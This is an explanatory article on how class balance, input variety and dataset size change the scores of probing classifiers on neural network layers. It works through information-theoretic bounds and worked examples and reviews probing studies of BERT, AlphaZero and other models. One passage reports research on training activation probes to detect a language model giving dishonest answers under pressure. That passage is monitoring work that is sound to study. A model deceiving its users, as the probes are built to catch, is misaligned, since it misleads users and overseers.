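# How a probe's training data changes what a network layer appears to know

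## What does a probe's score say about a layer?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. Nobody can recognize a concept such as "noun" or "check" in those numbers by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that guesses from one layer's activations whether the concept is present in the input. They often treat the share of correct guesses as the amount of information the layer holds about the concept. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) still describes linear probes as tests of what information is present in a network's activations. But the score also depends on the examples the researcher chose for the probe, so two people who probe the same layer with different examples can get quite different scores.

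### Building a probe

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the simple example of testing whether the first hidden layer of an English–French translation model carries information about which of the two languages the input is in. A researcher would test this as follows.

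1. She takes the finished network and freezes it, so that nothing she does later can change its weights.
2. She collects sentences and labels each one "English" or "French".
3. She runs every sentence through the network and saves the activations of the first hidden layer.
4. She sets some of the labelled examples aside and trains a classifier on the rest. The classifier sees only the saved activations, never the sentences.
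5. She scores the classifier on the examples she set aside.

The classifier is usually linear. For each label, it computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels, the probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary. Training adjusts the weights to make the probabilities of the correct labels as high as possible. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem, meaning that training cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

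The last step, testing on held-out examples, is needed because a probe with many weights and few training examples can fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warn that its measurements would then be meaningless. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the same method on language models, training one probe per layer on 80% of the examples and testing it on the other 20%.

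Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, distinguishes the original dataset, used to train the network, from the probing dataset, used to train and test the probe. For example, the network might have learned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, while the probing dataset consists of newspaper sentences with each word's part of speech marked. Belinkov writes the probe's performance as a function of the probe, the network, the original dataset and the probing dataset. A result reported as "layer 8 encodes part of speech with 87.8% accuracy" leaves out the probe and both datasets. Belinkov also remarked that the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition was "not well studied".

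### From guesses to bits

To ask how much of a score belongs to the layer, it helps to have a unit. Information theory supplies one, the bit, along with a measure of uncertainty called entropy. Suppose a label Y takes each value y with probability p(y). Its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Label entropy measures the uncertainty about a label before anyone looks at the activations. A label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is "yes" nine times in ten, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, since a guess of "yes" will usually be right.

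Looking at them may reduce it. Write R for the activations and H(Y | R) for the average uncertainty about the label that remains once R is known. The reduction is the mutual information:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

In Yetman's example, someone who learns that there is smoke becomes less unsure whether there is a fire. Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so a layer cannot hold more information about a label than the label's entropy. For the yes/no label with 0.47 bits of entropy, no layer of any network can hold more than 0.47 bits of information about the label.

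Computing H(Y | R) requires the true probability of each label given each possible pattern of activations, which is unknown. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) therefore calls the mutual information intractable and treats the probe as an approximation to the true probabilities. The probe's log loss reflects how good the approximation is. This loss is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so it is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 0.15 bits for 0.9, and 6.6 bits for 0.01.

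Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive the bound that connects the two. Let p be the true probability of the label given the activations and q the probe's estimate of it. Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits the expected log loss into two parts:

E[−log₂ q(Y | R)] = E[−log₂ p(Y | R)] + E[log₂ (p(Y | R) / q(Y | R))].

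The first part on the right is H(Y | R). The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones, and it is never negative. So the expected log loss is always at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, and

H(Y) − expected log loss ≤ I(Y; R) ≤ H(Y).

The left-hand side is the apparent information, which is what a researcher can measure. It can only be too low, apart from noise due to the finite test set.

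Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model from Google, with part-of-speech tags as labels. For English, the 16 tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe had a log loss of 0.23, which gives 3.38 bits of apparent information, or 94% of the ceiling. For Marathi, the figures were 3.17 and 0.76, which give 2.41 bits, or 76%. These figures don't show that BERT's activations are poorer in Marathi grammar, because the English probe trained on 203,762 words and the Marathi probe on only 2,997. For Basque, the probe had a higher log loss on BERT (0.36) than on fastText (0.29), a set of word vectors that ignores the sentence around a word. In theory, BERT's activations cannot hold less information about the tags than fastText does, because they identify the word and carry additional information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the Basque result to the difficulty of fitting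 probes on a finite training set, which left the BERT probe further from the truth than the fastText probe.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) uses this measure. It subtracts the probe's loss from the loss of a baseline with no access to the layer and calls the difference the Decodable Information Score.

Most papers report accuracy instead, which only loosely determines the apparent information. Take a label with two equally common values and two probes that are each right 80% of the time. The first is 80% confident on every example, so its log loss is 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of apparent information. The second is certain and right on 60% of the examples. On the other 40% it gives each value a probability of 50% and gets half right by chance. Its loss is 0.4 bits and its apparent information is 0.6 bits, more than twice as much at the same accuracy. A third probe might be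 right 80% of the time but 99% confident on every example. Its mistakes would then add so much to its loss that its apparent information would be −0.34 bits. This negative score reflects the probe's bad calibration and isn't evidence that the layer lacks information about the label.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, prove that this looseness holds more generally. They conclude that log loss is the sounder measure in theory, but that accuracy is a decent substitute in practice. In their speech experiments, though, the two measures sometimes ranked probes differently.

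Both H(Y) and I(Y; R) in the bound are averages over the population of inputs that the probing dataset samples. Switching to a dataset that samples a different population can therefore change the true mutual information, even if the network is frozen and the probe is perfect. A statement about "the information in layer 8" is incomplete unless it specifies the population of inputs.

### Why scores rise when information cannot

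Each layer of a network computes its activations from those of the layer before, so a later layer cannot hold more information about the label than an earlier one. This is the data processing inequality: if the later activations Z depend on the label X only through the earlier activations Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell almost without interruption from layer to layer, reaching 31% after the last block. This seems to contradict the fact they began from, that the pixels contain all the information about the image available to any later layer.

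Their answer depends on the form the information takes. Whether a photograph shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and that bit is already in the image file. They print the file as a page of hexadecimal code next to the picture. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help someone who needed to escape the lion. In their view, networks distil "computationally-useful *representations*" and are not about information content in the information theorist's sense.

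In a toy network, the first layer holds two independent numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the label is whether a equals b. The layer determines the label, so it holds the full bit of information about it. A linear probe can't extract any of that bit, because any weight on a that helps when b is +1 hurts just as much when b is −1. Training therefore leaves the weights at zero, the probe always assigns each label a probability of 50%, and the apparent information is 0 bits. The second layer computes |a + b|, which is 2 when the numbers match and 0 when they differ. A linear probe on this number is always right and can reach 1 bit, even though the second layer has lost information about the input, since a 2 could come from two +1s or two −1s.

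Choi and colleagues found signs of the same thing in XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers. On a word-recognition task, the linear probe's estimate peaked in the middle of the network and then declined. More powerful probes, up to retraining all the remaining layers, gave higher estimates. Much of the information that the linear probe missed in the late layers was still there, but in a form it could not use.

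The inequality covers a whole layer, but most probes of language models read the activations at a single word. Inside a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, information moves between words from one layer to the next, so the activations at one position can gain information about, say, a word's grammatical role. But when the word at that position already fixes the label, a rising probe score is as puzzling as it is for a whole layer. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* trained probes to recover a numerical score from the activations at the token that states the score. The fit was low in the first third of the layers and peaked above 0.85 (where 1 is perfect) in the last third, and the paper takes the low early values to mean that the score is "not yet explicitly represented". If a single token spells out the score, though, the first layer already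 distinguishes one score from another, and later layers only make it easier to read as a number with a weighted sum. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a less orderly curve for the identity of the input token, which linear probes recover less and less well, then somewhat better in later layers, then worse again near the end.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives "ease of reading" a formal definition. It fixes a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and defines usable information as the drop in the best achievable log loss when those predictors are given the activations. This equals ordinary mutual information if the family includes every possible predictor. If the family is restricted, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so processing the data can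 increase usable information. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which holds as much information as the plain text but is of almost no use to a reader who can't break the code. Decryption makes that information usable, and the layers of a network likewise create usable information for a linear probe.

Apparent information can thus serve as a lower bound on what the layer holds, or as an estimate of what a linear probe could use. Researchers disagree about which matters more. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the first, and hence for the most powerful probe available, because it gives the tightest bound. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a layer that encodes the answer, so they reject the worry behind control tasks, in which a probe has to learn random labels. But they acknowledge that if different sentences always produce different activations, BERT's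 activations for a whole sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then teach us about language rather than BERT, so they call for a proper measure of ease of extraction. That seems right, because usable information is the more interesting quantity for comparing layers, though each result then applies only to a linear probe.

This also makes a probe's success stronger evidence than its failure. Yetman compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but if the child gets lost, that does not show that the clues were missing.

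*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that estimates of usable information also assume the training examples and the held-out examples come from the same distribution. They need enough of both kinds of example, too. Xu and colleagues prove that, for typical families of predictors, the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as many. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the limited supply of data part of the definition of information.

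### Two bell curves

A simple model shows how these quantities change together. In it, the two classes are equally common, and the activations of examples with and without the concept form two bell curves of the same shape. The separation, Δ, is the distance between the two centres divided by the spread within each class. When each example has many activations, Δ is measured along the direction that best separates the classes.

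Along that direction, one curve is centred at 0 and the other at Δ, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best rule puts the boundary halfway, at Δ/2. An example is misclassified if it lies more than Δ/2 from its own centre towards the other, which happens with probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the same formula for any number of dimensions. The best possible accuracy is therefore Φ(Δ/2). Numerical integration gives the mutual information for the same cases.

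| Separation Δ | Best accuracy | Information in the layer (ceiling: 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 84% | 0.49 bits |
| 3 | 93% | 0.76 bits |

A probe that is right 69% of the time has found only a sixth of a bit of information about the concept, so accuracy makes the weak cases here look stronger than they are.

In this model, the log odds between the classes at position x are Δ(x − Δ/2). This is linear in x, so a linear probe can represent it exactly. With enough examples, the probe matches the true probabilities, and apparent information equals actual information. Real activations may not fit this model. In the toy network above, the first layer has Δ = 0 because both classes have the same average, yet it determines the label completely. Still, the model shows how a dataset can affect the score, because Δ depends on both the network and the examples the researcher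 picked. If she drops the borderline cases, the curves move apart and the score goes up, even though the network hasn't changed.

Four properties of the probing dataset can change a score in this way. Class balance, the share of examples with each label, sets the label entropy, which limits how much any layer can show about the label. The variety of the inputs determines whether the probe must detect the concept or can succeed by recognising repeated inputs. Separability, which is Δ in the bell-curve model, is how distinct the chosen examples with the concept are from those without it in the layer. The number of examples determines how close the trained probe gets to the best probe of its kind.

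## How does class balance change the score?

Most concepts are rare in ordinary data. Few positions in a chess game are checks, and most pairs of phrases in a news story refer to different things. A researcher who samples such data at random gets a probing dataset in which one label dominates. She can keep that imbalance or resample until both labels are equally common. She makes this choice for both the training set, where it changes the probe itself, and the test set, where it determines what the score means.

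### The same layer with fewer positives

In the bell-curve model with a separation of Δ = 1, the negatives (examples without the concept) centre on 0 and the positives (examples with it) centre on 1. When the classes are the same size, the best boundary lies halfway between the centres, and the probe is right 69% of the time. Always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time.

Now suppose that only 10% of the examples are positive. The network and both curves stay the same, but a doubtful example is now more likely to be negative, so the best boundary moves towards the positives. If π is the share of positives, the log odds at position x become

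Δ(x − Δ/2) + ln(π / (1 − π)).

The second term is zero when the classes are equal in size. It is −2.2 when 10% of the examples are positive, which moves the point where the log odds reach zero to x = 2.7, far beyond the centre of the positives. Only 4.5% of the positives and 0.35% of the negatives lie past that point, so the accuracy is 0.1 × 0.045 + 0.9 × 0.9965, or 90.1%.

When the probe scored 69%, it beat the majority baseline (the accuracy of always guessing the most common label) by 19 points. That baseline has now risen to 90%, and the probe beats it by only about a tenth of a point. The probe also misses more than 95% of the positives.

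Class balance can also change the shape of a curve across layers. Suppose that three successive layers have separations of 1, 2 and 3.

| Separation Δ | Best accuracy, equal classes | Best accuracy, 10% positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 96.6% |

With equal classes, accuracy rises 15 points from the first layer to the second and 9 from the second to the third, so the network seems to do most of its processing early. With 10% positives, the gains across the same three layers are 2.9 and 3.6 points, so it seems to do slightly more of its processing late.

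### Other ways to score the same probe

Several other scores give the rare class more weight, and most start from two rates. Recall is the share of positives that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. For a fixed boundary, neither rate depends on how common the positives are.

- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class.
- Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are positive.
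- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one label, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of both labels.
- AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score from the probe than a random negative one. In the bell-curve model it equals Φ(Δ/√2).

The table below shows them for the layer with Δ = 1. The middle column uses the most accurate boundary for 10% positives, and the last column keeps the halfway boundary.

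| Score | Equal classes, boundary at 0.5 | 10% positives, boundary at 2.7 | 10% positives, boundary at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 90% | 69% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 52% | 69% |
| Precision | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| Macro F1 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Balanced accuracy is often the first remedy people try, and it reveals when a probe always guesses the same class, because such a probe always scores 50%. But the score also depends on where the probe puts its decision boundary. Judging by the 52% in the middle column, the layer would seem to have almost no information about the concept, even though the activations separate the classes exactly as well as before.

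Macro F1 also depends on the boundary. Even with a fixed boundary, it changes with class balance because precision changes. With the boundary at 0.5, macro F1 is 0.69 for equal classes, 0.56 for 10% positives and 0.43 for 1% positives. At 1%, always answering "no" would score higher, at 0.50. So one concept can get a higher macro F1 than another because it is more common, not because the layer separates it better.

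Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, used macro F1 to probe networks trained on written formulas of molecules. They tested for 78 substructures, such as rings and acid groups, left the test sets with their natural imbalance, and plotted a majority baseline. For any one substructure, a pretrained network can be fairly compared with an untrained one because both are scored on the same test set. Comparisons between substructures are harder to interpret because their class balance can differ. Even untrained networks did very well on rings and much less well on other substructures. Karnysheva et al. suggest, plausibly, that rings leave a visible trace in the formula, such as the lowercase letters that mark atoms in aromatic rings. But if rings are also more common than the other substructures, some of the difference comes from how macro F1 responds to class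 balance.

AUROC stays the same in every column because it uses no boundary and compares positives with negatives one pair at a time. This makes it the best choice on the list for comparing layers. It can still overstate how well a probe would work as an alarm, because it averages over false positive rates that nobody would accept. The probe at Δ = 1 has an AUROC of 0.76, but its recall is only 9% if it may flag no more than 1% of negatives. At that threshold, if one input in a hundred is positive, more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

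Precision at the natural class balance is more useful for an alarm, but it is of little use for comparing layers because it depends on where the boundary is set. A probe that flags only one example, correctly, has perfect precision. In the table, moving the boundary back to 0.5 raises recall from 4.5% to 69% but lowers precision from 59% to 20%.

Imbalance also makes the fairer scores noisier. With 1,000 test examples split evenly, a balanced accuracy of 69% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, the standard error is about 7 points, because half the score depends on only 10 examples. One or two positives may then be enough to cause a bump in a curve across layers.

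If a paper reports recall and the false positive rate, readers can calculate accuracy, precision and F1 for any class balance. They can't do this from accuracy alone. The calculation works only if the researcher resampled at random within each class. If she balanced her data by choosing particular negatives, such as those most like the positives, she also changed the curves.

### How much information a rare concept can carry

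Label entropy is the most information any layer can hold about the label, and it falls as the classes become less balanced. The next table lists label entropy and the information in the layer at Δ = 1, computed by numerical integration.

| Share of positives | Ceiling (label entropy) | Information in the layer | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.16 bits | 16% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.06 bits | 13% |
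| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.007 bits | 9% |

When 99% of the answers are "no", there is little to be uncertain about, so the layer contains less information about the answer, and even a perfect probe would show the drop.

Suppose a study finds 0.3 bits of information about a common part of speech and 0.05 bits about a rare one. Those 0.05 bits may be most of the information available about the rare one, so the layer doesn't necessarily represent the common one six times as well. Dividing by the ceiling reduces the effect of class balance but doesn't eliminate it. The last column falls from 16% to 9% even though the two curves stay the same.

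Apparent information (the label entropy minus the probe's log loss) has an advantage over accuracy here because it already subtracts a baseline. If 10% of the labels are "yes", a probe that ignores the activations and always gives "yes" a 10% chance has a log loss equal to the label entropy. Its apparent information is therefore zero, even though its accuracy is 90%.

### The correction for guessing in the chess studies

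Some researchers subtract the baseline from accuracy by hand. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed a chess program that had learned by playing against itself. For yes/no concepts, such as whether the player is in check, they reported twice the accuracy minus one:

s = 2 × accuracy − 1.

A constant guess then gets 0 and a perfect probe gets 1. For numerical concepts, such as the total evaluation of a position, they used r², which is also 0 for a predictor that always returns the average value and 1 for a perfect one. They could therefore plot both kinds of concept on the same scale.

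The formula is right only if the classes are equal in size. If 90% of positions are not checks, a probe that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 0.9 and gets s = 0.8, which would look like strong evidence of a concept in the network. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every yes/no concept equal numbers of positives and negatives in the training, validation and test sets. They took the positions from 100,000 recorded games and removed duplicates. Balancing limited the data for rare concepts, but the smallest training set still had 50,363 positions.

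With equal classes, every yes/no concept has the same maximum of 1 bit and the same baseline, which makes the curves for different concepts easier to compare. However, the scores then describe an artificial population in which half of all positions are checks. Suppose a probe is right on 95% of checks and 95% of other positions, so s = 0.9. In games where 5% of positions are checks, only half of the positions it flags would be checks. This matters little for studying where in the network a concept appears, which was the aim here, but it would matter to anyone using the probe during a game.

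The numerical concepts didn't get the same treatment. Because r² compares the probe's errors with the spread of values in the test set, it can fall when the test positions have similar values, even if the errors stay the same size. A narrow range of values can therefore change the score, much as a dominant label can.

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the chess experiment on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with almost the same architecture as AlphaZero. They used the same formula and described it as accuracy "corrected for guessing". That description is correct only if they also made the classes equal, which their account of the method doesn't mention. Their probes' curves closely resemble the ones for AlphaZero, which suggests that they did, because unequal classes would have raised the scores in the early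 layers. They also ran a test with random labels, but it can't confirm this, because a score near zero would show that the random labels were balanced, not how many of the other positions were checks.

Replacing accuracy with balanced accuracy repairs the formula. The score then equals recall minus the false positive rate, so a constant guess gets 0 for any class balance. For the layer with Δ = 1 and 10% positives, the original formula gives 0.80 at the most accurate boundary, while the repaired formula gives 0.04. At the halfway boundary, the repaired formula gives 0.38, the same as for equal classes. The repair therefore works best with a probe whose boundary doesn't shift with the class balance.

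### A dataset where most answers are "no"

Class balance can also shrink the accuracy gap between a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture and random weights. In the bell-curve model, suppose the untrained network has a separation of 1 and the trained one a separation of 2. With equal classes, their best accuracies are 69% and 84%, a gap of 15 points. If 78% of the labels are negative, the accuracies are 80% and 88%, and the gap falls to 8 points because most of the examples are now easy for both networks.

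The figure of 78% comes from a real dataset, OntoNotes-Coref. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examines it along with 16 other datasets that researchers commonly use to probe language models for grammar and meaning. OntoNotes-Coref tests coreference. The probe gets the activations for two phrases, such as "Barack Obama" and "he", and has to decide whether they refer to the same thing. In the test data, 78.33% of the pairs have the label "no", so a probe that always answers "no" is right that often. The label entropy is 0.75 bits.

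Ray Choudhury and Kalra were mainly interested in test examples that a probe can answer by memorising its training set. On most of the datasets where such examples were common, removing them hurt probes on untrained networks more than probes on pretrained ones. The coreference data seemed to go against this pattern. Removing the examples there raised the linear probes' accuracy by 7.4% for an untrained BERT and by 2.9% for the pretrained BERT.

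They then resampled the data so that both labels were equally common. Accuracy fell, as they expected, and it fell by a larger percentage of its original value for the untrained networks than for the pretrained ones. With a small neural network as the probe, the difference between these percentages was 19.28 points for BERT and 7.08 for RoBERTa, a related language model. With a linear probe, it was 3.45 and 8.7 points.

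The accuracies on the balanced data are easier to interpret.

| Network | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 70.5% | 85.9% |
| BERT, untrained | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| RoBERTa, pretrained | 72.9% | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa, untrained | 58.4% | 73.1% |

The pretrained networks lead by 10 to 15 points, and the baseline is now 50%. All four linear probes score below the 78.33% that a constant guess would get on the original test set. Someone who compared the two sets of scores without checking the class balance might think the networks had become worse at coreference. The untrained networks still score well above 50%, so balancing the labels does not remove everything a probe can pick up without a trained network.

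### Balance in the training set

So far the probe has been the best one for its test set, but in practice its boundary depends on the class balance of its training set. In the bell-curve model, a linear probe with enough examples learns the log odds Δ(x − Δ/2) + ln(π / (1 − π)), where π is the share of positives in the training data. Class balance changes only the constant, so the weights on the activations stay the same and the probe ranks examples in the same order. AUROC therefore doesn't change, but any score that uses the boundary can.

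Log loss is especially sensitive to a mismatch in class balance between the training and test sets. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on equal classes at Δ = 1 and tests it on data with 10% positives. The probe's average log loss is 0.84 bits within each class, so its overall average is 0.84 bits for any mix of the two. The label entropy of the test set is only 0.47 bits, so the apparent information is −0.37 bits. If she subtracts 2.2 from each of the probe's log odds to correct for the new class balance, the apparent information rises to 0.06 bits, which is the amount the layer holds.

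A linear probe trained on rare positives has the opposite problem, because its boundary may lie so far out that it almost never answers "yes". Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, try to predict when this happens. They describe a dataset by three numbers: the ratio η of majority to minority examples, the separation Δ, and the number κ of examples per input dimension (for a probe, per activation). They multiply Δ by √κ to allow for the difficulty of learning from few examples. Writing D for the product, they get

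minority error = Φ(−D/2 + ln(η)/D),

majority error = Φ(−D/2 − ln(η)/D).

With η = 9, Δ = 1 and κ = 1, these give 95.5% and 0.35%, as in the example above. The taxonomy's first three regimes, "normal", "mild" and "extreme", depend on how fast the error changes as the imbalance grows. The fourth, "catastrophic", begins when η exceeds exp(Δ²κ/2).

The formulas are useful, but they contradict some of the paper's claims. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué state that the best classifier's overall error rises with imbalance, but at Δ = 1 and κ = 1 their formulas give an error that falls from 31% for equal classes to 9.9% for a ratio of 9 to 1. They also state that past the catastrophic threshold the classifier assigns every example to the majority. That threshold is the point where the boundary reaches the centre of the minority class, so the minority error there is only Φ(0), or 50%. Past it, the paper's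 own summary gives an average recall of 24% for Δ = 1.5 and 33% for Δ = 2, with κ = 1.

The factor √κ is also doubtful when κ is above 1. More training examples bring a probe closer to the best possible boundary, but they can't move the two curves further apart. At Δ = 1.5 and κ = 2, the paper gives an error of 14% for nearly equal classes, but the curves overlap so much that no classifier could get below 23%.

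Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué started with a balanced set of genomic data and removed examples of one class until the ratio reached 100 to 1. Logistic regression, the usual form of linear probe, had a recall of 75% to 80% with equal classes, almost zero at 20 to 1, and zero at 100 to 1. Precision mostly rose as recall fell, because the few examples that a classifier still flags are the clearest ones. Some of the drop in recall may come from having fewer minority examples to learn from, rather than from the imbalance itself. Either way, a probe with zero recall is weak evidence that a layer lacks a concept, and a researcher should check AUROC or move the decision boundary before drawing a conclusion.

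One of two common remedies is to discard majority examples until the classes are equal. Karnysheva and colleagues did this for their training sets, and it substantially improved the probes' macro F1 in preliminary experiments. The bell-curve model suggests that the benefit depends on the concept. With 10% positives in the test set, moving the boundary from its most accurate position to halfway between the classes raises macro F1 from 0.52 to 0.56 at Δ = 1 but lowers it from 0.76 to 0.71 at Δ = 2. Moving the boundary doesn't change the information in the layer.

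The second remedy is a class-weighted loss, which trains the probe on all the examples but counts each error on the rare class more heavily. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, the usual weights make each positive count 350 times as much as each negative. Both classes then have the same total weight, so the boundary ends up about where it would be if the classes were equal in size.

### Many negatives and a handful of positives

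Keeping the extra negatives is worthwhile if positives are very scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this case because they wanted to detect rare misbehaviour in language models. They expect a developer might have thousands of records of normal behaviour and only a few of a model deceiving its users.

They used two tasks. In the first, probes on layer 20 of Google's language model Gemma-2-9b had to tell spam emails from ordinary ones. In the second, probes on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta, had to detect dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what the model believes and then pressures it to say something else. For both tasks, they kept only examples where the model itself had the right answer.

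For each number of positives, they trained one set of probes with an equal number of negatives and another with all the negatives they had, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. They tested every probe on equal classes, so any difference came from the training data. They repeated each experiment with 10 random shuffles of the data and averaged the results for the five types of probe with the highest AUROC. The table shows the gain from using all the negatives, with recall measured at the boundary where the probe flags 1% of negatives.

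| Task | Positives in training | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Honesty | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Honesty | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

The extra negatives helped most when there were 10 or fewer positives, and made almost no difference to AUROC when there were 50 or more. The exception was recall on the honesty task, which improved slightly more with many positives than with few.

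A simple kind of probe shows why the gain in AUROC fades. This probe computes the average activations of the positives and of the negatives, and uses the line between the two averages as its direction. The random error in that direction has a variance proportional to

1/n₊ + 1/n₋,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 5 of each, this is 0.40. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 0.20, the same as with 10 of each. Unlimited negatives are therefore worth about as much as doubling a balanced training set. That is a big help to someone with 5 positives, but with 100 positives the sum only falls from 0.02 to about 0.01, and the direction was already accurate. Other probes may gain somewhat more, because extra negatives also show how the activations vary within a class.

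By the same sum, equal classes are better when the total number of examples is fixed. If a researcher can label only 20 examples and can choose which ones, 10 of each class give 0.20, while 2 positives and 18 negatives give 0.56. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the number of positives instead, so their unbalanced training sets were also much larger. Their experiment measures the value of extra negatives and can't show whether imbalance itself helps.

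Their linear probes and their probes on sparse autoencoder features also used a class-weighted loss, which they found to work better than resampling the examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. The weights cancelled the class imbalance in the training loss of both kinds of probe. An unweighted linear probe with a default boundary could still show the collapse in recall that Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué found.

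The benefit didn't carry over clearly to new kinds of data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031 with 1 to 10 positives. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered AUROC by 0.011 and recall by 0.059. This may be because 1,750 ordinary emails teach a probe a lot about ordinary emails, which helps less with text messages. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each word, also had lower AUROC with the extra negatives, so the advice doesn't hold for every kind of probe.

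They also added positives by asking another language model to write new spam emails based on the real ones. For the five best types of probe, doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance got worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. Balancing classes with synthetic examples therefore risks training the probe to detect whether a model wrote the text, which is easier than detecting the intended concept.

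Earlier studies looked at milder imbalance, with about 5% positives according to Tyagi and Heimersheim. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes on sparse autoencoder features cope better than ordinary probes with class imbalance, scarce data, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. They found no consistent advantage over strong ordinary methods.

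### Imbalance without labels

Class weights and corrected constants both require labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced a probe that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It runs each yes/no question through the model twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then looks for a direction in the activations that confidently classifies one version as true and the other as false, because exactly one of them is true.

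Before training, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" versions from those of each "yes" version, and does the same for the "no" versions. This stops the probe from just detecting the word "yes". CCS answers "yes" to a question if the "yes" version scores higher than the "no" version. After the subtraction, the average difference between the two is zero, so the boundary between "yes" and "no" answers always passes through the average of the whole dataset.

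With equal classes, that average lies halfway between the centres of the two classes, where the boundary should be. Suppose the centres are 3 apart, so that CCS can be right 93% of the time. If "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions, the average moves to within 0.3 of the centre of the "yes" class. CCS then gets only 62% of those questions right, and its overall accuracy falls to 66%, well below the 90% from always answering "yes". Training may make this worse. Most examples now lie close to the boundary, where CCS's answers are uncertain, so training for confidence can favour an unrelated feature that splits the questions more evenly. A supervised probe would learn a better constant from its labels, which CCS doesn't have.

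## What happens when the inputs repeat or compress easily?

Two probing datasets can have the same size and class balance even if one contains 5,000 different sentences and the other contains 100 sentences that each appear 50 times. A probe trained on the repetitive dataset can do well by recognising individual sentences, whether or not the layer represents the concept.

### Measuring the variety of the inputs

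Input entropy applies the formula for label entropy to the inputs, using each distinct input's share of the dataset in place of each label's. The entropy is about 3.3 bits if ten inputs appear 100 times each, and about 10 bits if 1,000 inputs appear once each. When no example repeats, the input entropy of N examples is log₂ N, so it depends only on the size of the dataset. It is the same for 1,000 inputs from different books as for 1,000 inputs made from one template by changing a single word each time.

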